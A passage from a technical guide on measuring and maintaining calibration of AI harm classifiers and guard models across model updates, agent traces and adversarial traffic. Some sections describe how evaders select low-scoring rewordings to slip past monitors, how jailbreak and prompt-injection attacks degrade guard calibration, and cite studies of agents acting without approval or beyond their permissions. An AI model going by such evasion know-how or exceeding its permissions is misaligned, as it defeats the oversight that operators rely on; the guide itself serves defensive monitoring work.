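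Real scores contain small differences, so the results are slightly better than this. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 3 to classify safety. It was more accurate overall with reasoning, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught only 13.8% of harmful items, compared with 40.0% without reasoning. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports a similar gap between a reasoning guard, which caught 10.1%, and a smaller direct classifier trained on the same data, which caught 44.8%. Those two guards also differ in architecture, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

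Asking the model to state its confidence as a number doesn't solve the problem. Chegini and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. At a false positive rate of 1%, they caught no harmful items on four of nine benchmarks using its stated confidence. Averaging the scores from runs with and without reasoning worked better in their tests on detecting false statements, generally matching or beating the better of the two.

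An operator who uses a reasoning guard should store the gap between the two label logits instead of a rounded probability. Scores of 0.9999 and 0.999999 both round to 1, but their logit gaps are 9.2 and 13.8, which a threshold can separate. The operator still has to check against labels whether the output with the larger gap is more likely to be harmful.

### Agents, tool calls and long conversations

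Many AI systems now work as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as email or a web browser. A guard may then have to judge a record of everything the agent did. In the training data for *UniGuard*, the average user prompt was 53 tokens long and the average agent record was 1,000.

These records can contain harm that no single message shows. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) explains that safety can depend on how requests, tool outputs and actions relate to one another. Opening a customer's file and sending an email may each be fine, but not if the email contains the file. *UniGuard* also lists failures such as acting without approval, trusting tool results too much and escalating gradually from a harmless start in long conversations. Agents can also fail by not doing something, such as a required check, but according to *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026),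 research on agent guards has concentrated on forbidden actions.

Guards made for ordinary messages can be badly calibrated on agent records. *UniGuard* tested several of these guards on ATBench, a benchmark of long tasks that involve tools. The table also gives F1 for comparison.

| Guard | Made for | F1 on ATBench | ECE on ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Prompts and responses | 10% | 49% |
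| Llama Guard 3 | Prompts and responses | 7% | 39% |
| AgentDoG | Agent records | 71% | 34% |
| UniGuard | Several formats | 66% | 8% |
| UniGuard without calibration training | Several formats | 66% | 26% |

In the same study, Qwen3Guard 0.6B had an ECE of 2% to 9% on ordinary prompts and responses, so its good calibration there didn't carry over to agents. AgentDoG gave the best verdicts in the table, but its confidence was far from its accuracy. The two versions of UniGuard classified equally well, and the difference in their calibration came from the calibration training. The study also tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as guards, but it reports no ECE for them because their APIs didn't return the token probabilities needed to calculate it.

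Guards can also become worse at separating harmful from harmless actions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations, with a 9% false alarm rate, but only 54% of malicious instructions planted in tool-use tasks, with a 10% false alarm rate. According to the paper, this is because categories of harmful content only partly match the rules an agent can break.

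Guards raise more false alarms on longer tasks. In *DreamGuard* (2026), as in many monitoring systems, a whole task counts as flagged if the guard flags any step. *ScopeJudge* (2026) studied security-testing agents that made between 6 and 170 tool calls per task, averaging 49. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls, and the errors are independent, it will flag 6% of harmless tasks with 6 calls, 39% with 49 and 82% with 170. A new agent that takes more steps will therefore trigger more false alarms even if the guard scores each call as accurately as before.

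Length alone can also make harm harder to detect. *Safety Reconstructed* added harmless filler to prompts and varied the position of the harmful part. Several guards did much worse when the harmful part came early in a long text. Standard benchmarks may miss this problem because, as Na points out, most of them use short texts or put the decisive content near the start. The filler test measured F1, so it doesn't show how calibration changes with length.

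### Compare the curves before launch

An operator can look for these problems before a new model goes live by comparing its answers with the old model's.

1. Run the same recent prompts through both models. For agents, run the same tasks in a sandbox, where tool calls can't affect real systems.
2. Score all the answers with the same version of the guard, using the production instructions, reasoning mode and length limit.
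3. Sample each model's answers separately from every score band, and record how much traffic each label represents.
4. Mix the samples and have the same annotators label them without knowing which model wrote each answer.
5. Draw a calibration curve with uncertainty bands for each model.

Because the prompts are the same, a clear difference between the curves must come from the new model's answers. Suppose the operator labels 400 answers per model in each of the two upper score bands.

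| Score band | Harmful, old model | Harmful, new model | Odds of harm, old | Odds of harm, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 40 (10%) | 16 (4%) | 0.111 | 0.042 |
| Above 0.7 | 240 (60%) | 144 (36%) | 1.5 | 0.563 |

The scores are now too high in both bands. The odds of harm have fallen by a factor of about 2.7 in both, which suggests that the new model simply produces fewer harmful answers, so one correction to the log-odds might be enough. If the harm rate had fallen only in the top band, the operator would need to fit a new curve. If the new model's harmful answers no longer scored higher than its harmless ones, the operator would need a better guard.

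The number of labels needed depends on the score band. For an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, an operator needs about 380 labels per model if the harm rate in the top band falls from 60% to 50%, and about 4,700 per model if the rate in the lowest band rises from 0.5% to 1%. An operator who can't label that many answers should at least read the new model's low-scoring answers to the riskiest prompts, where a missed harm is most likely. This check can reveal a problem but can't be used to estimate the overall harm rate.

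*ScopeJudge* is a useful example of how to label agents' actions. Five graders labelled all 4,897 tool calls in 100 tasks, and 7.7% of the calls went beyond what the agent had permission to do. The researchers kept violations at their natural rate, because adding more would have distorted precision. As with conversations, the operator should resample whole tasks to calculate uncertainty bands.

Replayed prompts can't show how users will respond to the new model's answers or what new uses they will find for it, so the operator should label a fresh sample of live traffic in the first weeks after launch and compare its calibration curve with the pre-launch one.

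## Recheck the scores when the classifier or its underlying model is updated

In the simplest classifier update, the new score is an increasing function g of the old one, so messages keep their order and the operator can replace any old threshold t with g(t). If messages that used to score 0.8 now score 0.6, they are as harmful as before, and a threshold left at 0.8 blocks too few messages. Retraining usually changes the order, because it is meant to correct particular mistakes. When the order changes, no conversion formula can reproduce the old decisions, and the operator needs labeled messages to find out what the new scores mean.

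### How Perspective's scores changed

If Jigsaw repeats its isotonic regression on the half-toxic reference set for every new version of Perspective, a cutoff such as 0.8 can stay useful across updates. Each time, about 80% of the reference comments scoring 0.8 will be toxic, but this rate holds only for the reference set.

Suppose the set contains 80 insults and 20 friendly comments with swear words. The old version can't tell them apart and scores them all 0.8, which is right on average. The new version scores the insults 1 and the friendly comments 0, which is also right. On a gaming forum with 20 insults and 80 friendly comments, a rule that blocks scores of 0.8 or more would block all 100 comments before the update and only 20 after it.

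In May 2022, Wu and Resnick noticed that Perspective had begun to return much lower scores for many comments. They treated the old and new versions as separate classifiers and drew a calibration curve for each, using their labelled comments from August 2021. After the change, any given score corresponded to a higher probability of toxicity. Both curves lay below the diagonal, so the new scores were still too high, but by less than the old ones.

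The update therefore improved calibration on those comments, but a threshold that an operator had chosen from the first curve would now have let through comments the operator meant to block.

The change also affected estimates of the amount of toxicity. The plain average of the scores dropped sharply in May on all three platforms that Wu and Resnick studied. Estimates that used the calibration curves rose slightly on Reddit and YouTube and fell slightly on Twitter. Real toxicity is unlikely to have fallen suddenly and lastingly in the same week as the update, so the update itself almost certainly caused the sharp drop in scores.

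### What rescoring did to published results

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how Perspective's updates affected research. In February 2023 they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, whose original scores dated from before September 2020. The dataset originally had 25,000 sentences in each quarter of the score range. After rescoring, the lowest quarter had 48,600 and the highest had 5,228.

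The builders had split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. The number of prompts with a toxicity score above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, and the average prompt score fell from 0.29 to 0.19. A calibrated classifier's average score equals the share of toxic items, so at most one of these versions was calibrated on the prompts, unless readers' opinions of what is toxic changed just as much between the two scorings. The study had no new human labels, so it can't show which version was closer to the truth.

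The update also changed how the prompts ranked by score, since some rose above 0.5 while thousands fell below it. A conversion formula that kept the prompts in the same order could have moved them across 0.5 in only one direction, so no such formula could turn the old scores into the new ones.

Scores for severe toxicity and threats changed more than those for toxicity. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the average distance that scores would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. This distance was 0.10 for toxicity, 0.15 for severe toxicity and 0.19 for threats. An operator who uses several categories should therefore check each one after an update.

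Such changes can make AI models look safer than they are. A common test has a language model continue each prompt 25 times and records the highest toxicity score. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, GPT-3's average highest score on toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.62 when researchers rescored the same text. A newer model tested in 2023 could therefore have appeared to beat GPT-3's published result without being less toxic.

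Many researchers also kept the published scores for the prompts and got new scores only for the continuations. This made models look less toxic than when Pozzobon and colleagues scored both prompts and continuations with the same version, probably because the old "toxic" group contained thousands of prompts that the newer version scored as non-toxic, and milder prompts tend to get milder continuations.

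In April 2023 the researchers rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that was only about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed places in the ranking from least to most toxic, though the least toxic models hardly moved. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many of the models were nearly tied, so even a small change in the scores could reorder them. After rescoring, the models in 17th to 34th place all had shares between 8.3% and 10.1%.

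Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained the changes. Jigsaw had a mailing list for updates but said it couldn't announce every update and that scores might change without notice.

### Detect an update and reuse the old labels

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that the maintainers of benchmarks like HELM keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, the maintainers should rescore all the earlier models too. An operator can do the same every day with the fixed set of messages described earlier, provided it covers every language and category that matters. This needs no new labels, because the operator only compares today's scores with yesterday's.

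A change in the control scores doesn't show whether calibration is better or worse. To find out, the operator can follow Wu and Resnick by running the new version on messages that people have already labelled. This requires the original text and any context the classifier received, so the operator should store those along with the scores.

The sampling weights matter more here than they did for the old version, because choosing messages by score preserves the calibration curve only for that score. In the earlier example, each label represented 200 messages in the middle band and 50 in the top band. Suppose the new version scores 50 of the labelled messages at about 0.4.

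| Old score band | Labelled messages now at 0.4 | Harmful | Messages each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 10 | 1 | 200 |
| Above 0.7 | 40 | 24 | 50 |

A simple count gives a harm rate of 25 out of 50, or 50%. With the weights, it is 1,400 out of 4,000, or 35%. An operator who ignored the weights would conclude that the new score was 10 percentage points too low, when it is 5 points too high.

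The operator can rescore the old labeled sample with the new version and have a usable calibration curve on the day of the update. That curve describes the old traffic, so if the traffic has changed since the sample was taken, the operator still needs a fresh sample.

### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher quotas after February 2026 and offers no direct help with migration. Once the service closes at the end of December, nobody will be able to score a new comment with it or check an old score. Operators who still use it should run their labelled messages and a sample of recent traffic through it before then, and save the results with the date.

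Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive contains record identifiers and scores but not the texts, some of which have probably disappeared from the platforms that hosted them. Researchers can still use the texts that remain to draw the last version's calibration curve or compare its scores with a successor's. The scores are likely to differ on long comments because Perspective scored only the first 501 characters, a limit not mentioned in its published documentation. Hartmann and colleagues advise using the archive only for comparisons with the past, and using human labels or calibrated open-weight classifiers for new evaluations.

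They also set out ten requirements for a successor. The first is that every result name a fixed version of the classifier that others can still run. Other requirements include that scores reflect how much people agree, that developers report performance separately for each language, and that several institutions share the funding so that one withdrawal can't end the service. The researchers argue that the main obstacle isn't technical, since other projects already work this way. For example, EleutherAI's widely used evaluation software gives each test a version number, which contributors raise whenever they make a change that affects results.

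A fixed version wouldn't have kept Perspective calibrated. Hartmann and colleagues accept that retraining was justified, because slurs and coded language change, and a frozen classifier would gradually miss more of them. Version numbers would have warned users that they needed to draw a new curve and given them time to do it.

An operator who downloads an open-weight guard controls when its weights change, but the guard also reads a written policy in its prompt. Editing one sentence of that policy can change the scores, so the prompt needs a version number too. Hartmann and colleagues observe that people track changes to such prompts no more carefully than companies tracked changes to models.

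### Can an operator pin OpenAI's moderation model?

OpenAI warns that upgrades may force users to recalibrate their policies, so operators need to know which version produced a score. Every example in its developer guide, *Moderation*, requests "omni-moderation-latest", an alias that can point to a different model after an upgrade. The sample response also gives the alias as the model's name. If real responses do the same, operators can't tell from their logs when the model changed.

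In its June 2026 information sheet, OpenAI describes a dated version, "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", as available through the API. This partly answers Hartmann and colleagues' criticism that the service offers a single alias. But OpenAI doesn't show a request that uses the dated name in either document, or promise to keep the version available for any length of time. An operator can try requesting it and check which name the API returns. The control set is still worth running, since it would detect a change even if the name stayed the same.

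OpenAI has also changed how it describes the scores. In 2024 it called them probabilities that content violates its policies, but its current guide describes them as the model's "confidence" that the content belongs to a category. The new wording leaves unclear how often a message with a given score is harmful, so operators have to measure that themselves.

Some low scores mean only that the input wasn't evaluated for that category. Hate, harassment and several other categories cover text but not images. OpenAI says an image sent by itself gets a score of 0 in those categories, but an example in its guide shows an image with 0.001 for harassment, so looking for exact zeros isn't a reliable way to find these scores. A separate field lists the input types each category score applies to, and operators should leave a score out of the calibration curve if its list is empty. If OpenAI later extends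 one of these categories to images, the scores for images could rise suddenly.

### When each new AI model is also a new classifier

In Anthropic's self-assessment method, the Claude model that writes an answer also assesses the conversation for misuse, so a single release changes both the chatbot's answers and the classifier that judges them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system prompts this assessment by adding a short hidden instruction after each answer. The assessment covers whether the request was potentially harmful, the kind of harm, whether the model refused, and how high a priority the conversation should have for human review.

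At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another AI model, not with people. Results also depend heavily on the model used. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96% at the same false positive rate.

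Zhang and colleagues present this dependence as an advantage, because the assessments improve as the models do. It also means each release needs its own calibration curve. Reviewers use the priority score to decide what to read first. It isn't meant as a probability, so finding out how often a given priority corresponds to real harm requires labels.

If the number of high-priority conversations doubles after a release, users may be making more harmful requests, the new model may be giving worse answers, or it may be assigning high priorities more freely. Having the new model assess a stored set of the old model's conversations would isolate the last possibility, because neither the requests nor the answers would have changed. Anthropic's training may limit this kind of change. 凤凰网 reports that the training rewards Claude for assigning priorities close to those of a stronger teacher model,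 which should keep the scale fairly stable as long as the teacher stays the same.

### Classifiers built on a language model's embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. A small classifier can multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results to get a harm score. This takes little extra compute when the language model has to process the text anyway. Anthropic uses a related method in *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, where small classifiers called probes reuse a model's internal computations. A classifier's weights suit one particular language model, and after that model is updated, the same position in the embedding may represent something else.

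In *I CAN'T BELIEVE IT'S NOT ROBUST*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that even tiny changes can ruin such a classifier. They took 10,000 Civil Comments, half of them toxic, and computed embeddings with two of Alibaba's Qwen models. They scaled every embedding to length 1 and trained a logistic regression classifier on 70% of the comments. They then changed the test embeddings artificially, rather than by updating the language model, and rescaled them to length 1 without retraining the classifier.

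The classifier's reported AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The confidence version of ECE rose from 1.2% to 22.6% at the largest change, although a chart in the same paper gives 6.1% and 26.9%. Most of the rise follows from the loss of accuracy. The classifier was right on only 51.7% of comments, with an average confidence of 73%, so its ECE had to be at least 21%. Recalibration couldn't have made the classifier useful again, because the scores no longer contained any information about harm.

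Sahoo and colleagues say that this happened after a shift of about one degree. That is wrong for their main experiment, which added independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 numbers. The typical size of a number in such an embedding is 1/√896, or about 0.033, so the noise was about 60% as large as the numbers themselves. Its total length was

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6.

The original embedding has length 1, and random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to it. Adding noise of length 0.6 therefore turned the embedding by arctan(0.6), or about 31 degrees.

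| Noise in each number | Total length of noise | Angle | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 17° | AUC fell by less than 5% |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 31° | AUC about 0.50 |
| 0.028 | 0.84 | 40° | AUC 0.4975 |
| 0.15 | 4.5 | 77° | AUC still close to 0.50 |

By these figures, the classifier withstood a turn of about 17 degrees with little damage, which is almost the opposite of the headline claim.

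The one-degree figure fits another of the paper's tests, which moved every embedding by a total of 0.02 in the same direction. According to the paper's formula, this adds nearly the same amount to every comment's log-odds, so the comments should keep almost the same order and AUC should barely change. But Sahoo and colleagues report that all three kinds of change they tested brought AUC down to between 0.46 and 0.52 at the largest size, which the published formula doesn't seem to explain.

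The sudden collapse under random noise is also puzzling. If a linear classifier's scores follow a bell curve within each class, doubling the noise that lowers AUC from 0.85 to 0.80 should lower it to about 0.72, not 0.50. Something else may have contributed, such as a difference in how the code processed the original and altered embeddings. Someone should rerun the experiment before operators rely on the noise level at which the classifier failed.

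The paper's comparison of a base model with an instruction-tuned one is also weak because the instruction-tuned model was larger, with 4 billion parameters to the base model's 0.6 billion. Sahoo and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned model's embeddings separated toxic from harmless comments less clearly, and they attribute this to the tuning, but the difference in size could also be responsible.

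In an appendix, the researchers acknowledge that their artificial changes may not resemble real updates and that they don't know how large real changes are. Light fine-tuning might rotate the embeddings very little, while a model trained from scratch might arrange them so differently that the old weights would be useless.

As the classifier's accuracy fell to near chance, its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%. The noise pushed many comments to the wrong side of the decision boundary but didn't move them closer to it, so the classifier's wrong predictions still had high confidence. An operator who watched only average confidence might have seen a modest decline and done nothing.

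Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining such classifiers with every model update. This is sensible whatever the true failure point is, and it can be done without labelling new texts. The operator computes new embeddings for texts that people have already labelled, trains the classifier on some of them and plots its calibration curve using the rest. The operator could also test the old classifier on the new embeddings to measure the effect of a real update, which this experiment could only simulate.

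## Check the scores on adversarial inputs

People who want harmful messages to get past the classifier keep the versions that score low, so harmful messages accumulate among the scores that suggest a message is safe. A new slang term or a new AI model can also push scores up or down, but neither is aimed at the classifier.

Attackers who try several wordings and keep the one with the lowest score can make scores on adversarial inputs too low, even if the classifier scores each wording as well as it ever did. Suppose it gives 5% of harmful wordings a score below 0.1. If someone tries 20 independent wordings, the chance that at least one scores below 0.1 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real rewordings of one message resemble one another, so the chance usually rises by less than this.

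### What selection does to the calibration curve

Suppose 1,000,000 messages a month score below 0.1, with a mean score of 0.005, and 5,000 of them (0.50%) are harmful. People evading the classifier then add 5,000 harmful messages that they selected to score low, with a mean score of 0.05. The harm rate nearly doubles to 0.995% (10,000 of 1,005,000), but the mean score rises only from 0.0050 to 0.0052, which would barely be visible on a chart of average scores. Detecting the rise in the harm rate from random samples takes thousands of labels.

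The high scores can become wrong too. Suppose those 5,000 messages would otherwise have scored about 0.9, in a group of 10,000 messages of which 9,000 were harmful. Without them, 4,000 (80%) of the remaining 5,000 are harmful, so the high scores are now too high, while the low scores are too low. The correction for label shift moves all scores in the same direction, so it would make either the high scores or the low scores less accurate.

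### Guard models under jailbreak attacks

Liu and colleagues also measured the ECE of guard models on the jailbreak prompts themselves. For the six guards that judge both prompts and answers, the table compares this with their ECE on the answers and on plain harmful requests from the same benchmark family.

| Guard | Plain harmful prompts | Jailbreak prompts | Answers to jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
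| Llama Guard | 68.1% | 69.3% | 30.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 30.3% | 59.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.8% | 46.2% | 20.8% |
| Aegis Defensive | 50.5% | 40.4% | 21.5% |
| Aegis Permissive | 59.4% | 54.4% | 12.1% |
| WildGuard | 6.3% | 34.9% | 13.1% |
| Average | 37.2% | 50.8% | 20.5% |

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 had the lowest error of the guards on plain requests, but their error was more than five times as high on jailbreak prompts. The underlying requests weren't identical in the two sets, so the attacks may not explain the whole difference.

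WildGuard nevertheless reached an F1 score of 92.8% on the jailbreak prompts. F1 depends only on the verdicts, so two guards can have the same F1 and very different calibration. For example, two guards that each catch 87 of 100 harmful prompts both have an F1 of 93%, whatever their confidence scores.

- The first guard scores the prompts it catches 1 and the others 0. It is 100% confident and right 87% of the time, so its ECE is 13%.
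- The second guard scores the prompts it catches 0.52 and the others 0.48. It is 52% confident and right 87% of the time, so its ECE is 35%.

WildGuard's figures look more like the second guard's. If all the jailbreak prompts were harmful, its F1 implies that it caught about 87% of them and missed 13%. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than this error rate, so at least 21 of the 35 percentage points would have to come from correct verdicts with too little confidence. That is surprising because Liu and colleagues found WildGuard overconfident on other data. A reliability diagram for these prompts would help explain the difference.

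All six guards had a lower ECE on the answers than on the prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because jailbreaks change the prompts more than the answers. The mix of labels may also contribute, since some answers are harmless refusals. The result supports screening answers as well as prompts where attacks are common, but an average ECE of 20% is still poor.

### Tests with only attacks, and tests with very few

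A test set that contains only harmful items can't show whether harm scores are calibrated. The harm rate is 100% at every score, so any score below 1 counts as an error. The three-score classifier in the earlier example was perfectly calibrated at launch, yet it gave the 220 harmful messages an average score of 0.52. On those messages alone, its scores would seem 48 percentage points too low.

Mixing a few attacks into a large harmless set has the opposite fault, because it can hide poor calibration on the attacks. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three detectors of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads. On one set of 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, a version of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 had an ECE of 0.062, but on the attacks alone its ECE was 0.907. Attacks made up 7% of the set, so a detector that scored everything 0 would have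 had an ECE of about 0.07.

Biswas proves that when attacks are rare, missing them adds little to the expected calibration error (ECE). If a detector gives m attacks scores near 0 in a set of N items, those misses add at most m/N to the ECE, and m/N approaches zero as harmless traffic grows.

The 0.907 figure is 1 minus the attacks' average score, so the detector missed most of them. Biswas calls the detector severely miscalibrated on the attacks, but its low scores were less wrong as probabilities, since probably only about 6% of the items it scored near 0 were attacks.

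However, the attacks that the detectors missed always had an average score of about 0.01 or less, even though the share missed ranged from 1% to 97% across the three detectors and several kinds of attack. A slightly lower threshold would therefore catch few of them. Biswas also ran hidden instructions against two live language models, and the detectors had missed most of those that worked.

### Train for consistent scores

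People trying to evade a classifier gain most when messages with the same meaning get very different scores. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, describe a guard model that rated one polite refusal 98% likely to be safe and another only 41%. They used a language model to reword AI responses and discard rewordings that changed the meaning. They then trained guard models, without human labels, to give the remaining versions of each response the same score.

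When the researchers used the average as the common score, the guards drifted towards calling everything safe, and their accuracy fell. A more cautious rule worked better. For example, if a few versions looked much safer than the rest, the rule used a safety score near the bottom of the range.

With this rule, ECE on a benchmark of AI responses fell from 28.3% to 18.5% for the smaller Llama Guard 3 model and from 25.6% to 18.3% for the larger one. Pinneri and Louizos describe this as a reduction of 35–40%, but their figures give 35% and 28%. Average ECE across six guards fell only from 27.3% to 24.2%. It rose for both Granite Guardian models, from 4.7% to 8.9% for one and from 8.7% to 12.7% for the other.

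A short formula helps to explain the mixed results. If all versions of a response have the same correct label y, their average Brier score is

(mean score − y)² + variance of the scores.

A guard's scores can be consistent across versions of a response and still be wrong on average. For example, a guard could score every version of a harmful response 0.1.

The study covers ordinary rewording, not deliberate evasion. On writing styles that weren't in the training data, three of the six guards changed "clearly safe" verdicts more often after training than before. The filter for rewordings also accepted many bad matches. On a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were similar enough in meaning, although a much stricter setting raised this to 92%. Training on mismatched pairs could teach a guard to ignore real differences in meaning.

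### Certify calibration under small changes

A certificate is a mathematical limit on the effect of any small change to an input, including changes that nobody has tried. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) reports that tiny changes to images raised one classifier's ECE from 3.7% to 47.2% without altering a single classification, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the loss of calibration.

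Their method starts with two guarantees for each image. No change up to size R can alter the verdict, and the classifier's confidence must stay between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The worst possible Brier score then uses l for every correct verdict and u for every wrong one:

(1/N) × [Σ over correct verdicts (1 − l)² + Σ over wrong verdicts u²].

Suppose a verdict has a confidence of 0.9, with limits of 0.8 and 0.95. In the worst case, its penalty rises from 0.01 to 0.04 if it is correct and from 0.81 to 0.90 if it is wrong.

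ECE is harder to certify because a small change can move an image into another bin. Emde and colleagues search for the worst case numerically, and the search may miss it. The results also worsen quickly as larger changes are allowed. For classifiers of small photographs that were already trained to resist attacks, the worst-case ECE rose from 11% to 56% when the permitted change was made 20 times as large. Extra training against attacks on calibration reduced the 56% to 47%.

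*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate limit on calibration error for each confidence bin. Each limit is the observed calibration gap plus allowances for sampling error and for the classifier's sensitivity to small input changes. For one common type of network, the limits held in at least 95% of bins on familiar medical images, but in only 23% to 57% on images from a different distribution. Even on familiar images, they were on average 44 to 59 percentage points away from the actual error, which makes them almost useless in practice. The researchers only estimate the sensitivity, and call the work an exploratory first step.

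Research on text classifiers has mostly certified the verdict rather than the score. *CluCERT* (2025) defines a certificate as a guarantee that the verdict stays the same if no more than a set number of tokens change. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) also allows tokens to be added or removed. Its system classifies many copies of a text, each with random tokens deleted, and takes the most common verdict. The paper also proves limits on how far each verdict's share of the copies can move. Putting those limits into a formula like the one above could perhaps certify a Brier score.

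Such a certificate would still cover only a few edits, and the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence in one edit, while a complete rewording may leave the meaning unchanged. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Certificates also can't cover a harmful message that someone writes from scratch.

### Whether a correct score exists

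If evaders react to the threshold, there may be no correct score. Suppose a platform blocks messages that score 0.5 or more and gives the same score to every message of a certain type. If that score is below 0.5, evaders use this type and 80% of the messages are harmful, so the score is too low. If it is 0.5 or more, evaders stop using this type and only 10% are harmful, so the score is too high.

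*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes the same problem in epidemics. A forecast of many cases can lead to social distancing, which prevents the cases.

Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who randomises can still be approximately calibrated. In the example, the platform could give four-sevenths of the messages a score of 0.499 and the rest 0.501. If evaders respond to each score, 80% of the first group and 10% of the second are harmful, which averages 50%. But the scores would be useless for choosing which messages to block. Perdomo shows that calibrated predictions can fail in this way, explaining none of the variation in outcomes. The proof also assumes that the inputs stay the same, but evaders rewrite them.

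The harm rate among last week's messages with a given score is still well defined, and an operator can estimate it from labels, but it may not hold after the threshold changes. Boeken and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, such as the number of cases with and without social distancing. Similarly, an operator can record the threshold in force when they measure each calibration curve. This only partly solves the problem, because evaders can learn new ways around an unchanged threshold.

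### Report adversarial and ordinary traffic separately

Operators should draw one calibration curve for traffic that is likely to contain evasion and another for everything else. They need to split the traffic using facts known before labelling, such as whether an account has recently had several messages blocked. The suspicious group must keep its harmless messages, because without them its harm rate would be 100% at every score.

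Suppose that, in the first example, 20,000 of the low-scoring messages come from such accounts, including 4,000 of the 5,000 that evaders selected.

| Messages scored below 0.1 | Number | Harmful | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,005,000 | 10,000 | 0.995% |
| From suspicious accounts | 20,000 | 4,080 | 20.4% |
| From other accounts | 985,000 | 5,920 | 0.60% |

The same low score now means a 20% chance of harm for the suspicious accounts and 0.6% for the others. A random sample of 100 messages from the suspicious accounts would contain about 20 harmful ones, so the operator would notice the problem with far fewer labels. The operator still has to sample the other accounts, because evaders can open new ones.

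Results from deliberate attack tests belong in a third report. Testers choose how many attacks to include, so the harm rate in these tests doesn't indicate the rate in live traffic. The share of attacks missed and the average score of those misses are more useful. *Safety Reconstructed* also reports an "overconfident error rate", the share of all test items that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. For attack tests, operators should calculate this rate separately for harmful and harmless items, so that false alarms don't obscure the attacks that got through.

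## Test for decay with labelled samples

An operator can detect calibration decay by measuring calibration at launch and again on newly labelled samples, then comparing the results. The main difficulties are that small samples miss real changes and frequent checks produce false alarms.

### A monthly routine

1. At launch, freeze a baseline. Store the labelled sample, the calibration curve, the edges of the score bands, and the versions of the classifier, its prompt and the content policy.
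2. Each month, label a new sample from the same score bands, with the fixed set of old messages mixed in.
3. Use the fixed set to check whether the annotators or the classifier have changed.
4. Calculate the calibration intercept and slope, the Brier score and its components, and the AUC.
5. Draw separate curves for each language, source and harm category that has enough labels.
6. Compare the results with the baseline as well as with last month.

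Comparing each month's sample only with the previous month's would hide slow decay. Suppose the harm rate in the top band falls from 60% by one percentage point a month, and the operator labels 200 messages from that band each month. The monthly change is a fifth of its standard error, which is too small to detect. After a year, the gap from the baseline is 12 points, or 2.4 standard errors.

### The calibration intercept and slope

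Two numbers summarise most changes in a calibration curve. The operator fits a straight line to the log-odds:

log-odds of harm = a + b × log-odds of the score.

The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1. It is 0 if the scores are right on average, negative if they are too high and positive if they are too low. The calibration slope is the value of b when the operator fits both a and b. It is 1 if the scores are spread out correctly. A slope below 1 means the scores are spread too widely, as in an example from *Perioperative risk scores* where a model predicts risks near 0% and 100% for groups whose real risks are 25% and 75%. If the slope is above 1, the scores are too close together.

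The earlier example with three scores shows why both the intercept and the slope matter. In the later sample, the harm rates at scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 were 15%, 35% and 65%. The intercept is exactly 0 because the average score still equals the base rate. The slope is 0.53, with a standard error of about 0.05, so the loss of calibration is clear.

In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) use the same two-number correction and find that it fits many kinds of miscalibration. Because the correction is a straight line, it can't describe a fault confined to the middle of the score range, so the operator should keep plotting the full curve.

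### What each pattern suggests

| Intercept | Slope | AUC | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | About 1 | Steady | Less harm in the traffic, or more lenient annotators |
| Above 0 | About 1 | Steady | More harm in the traffic, or stricter annotators |
| About 0 | Below 1 | Lower | New language or topics that the classifier misreads, or evasion |
| About 0 | Above 1 | Steady | An update that made the scores less extreme |
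| About 0 overall, but not in some groups | About 1 | Steady | Errors in different languages or sources that cancel out |

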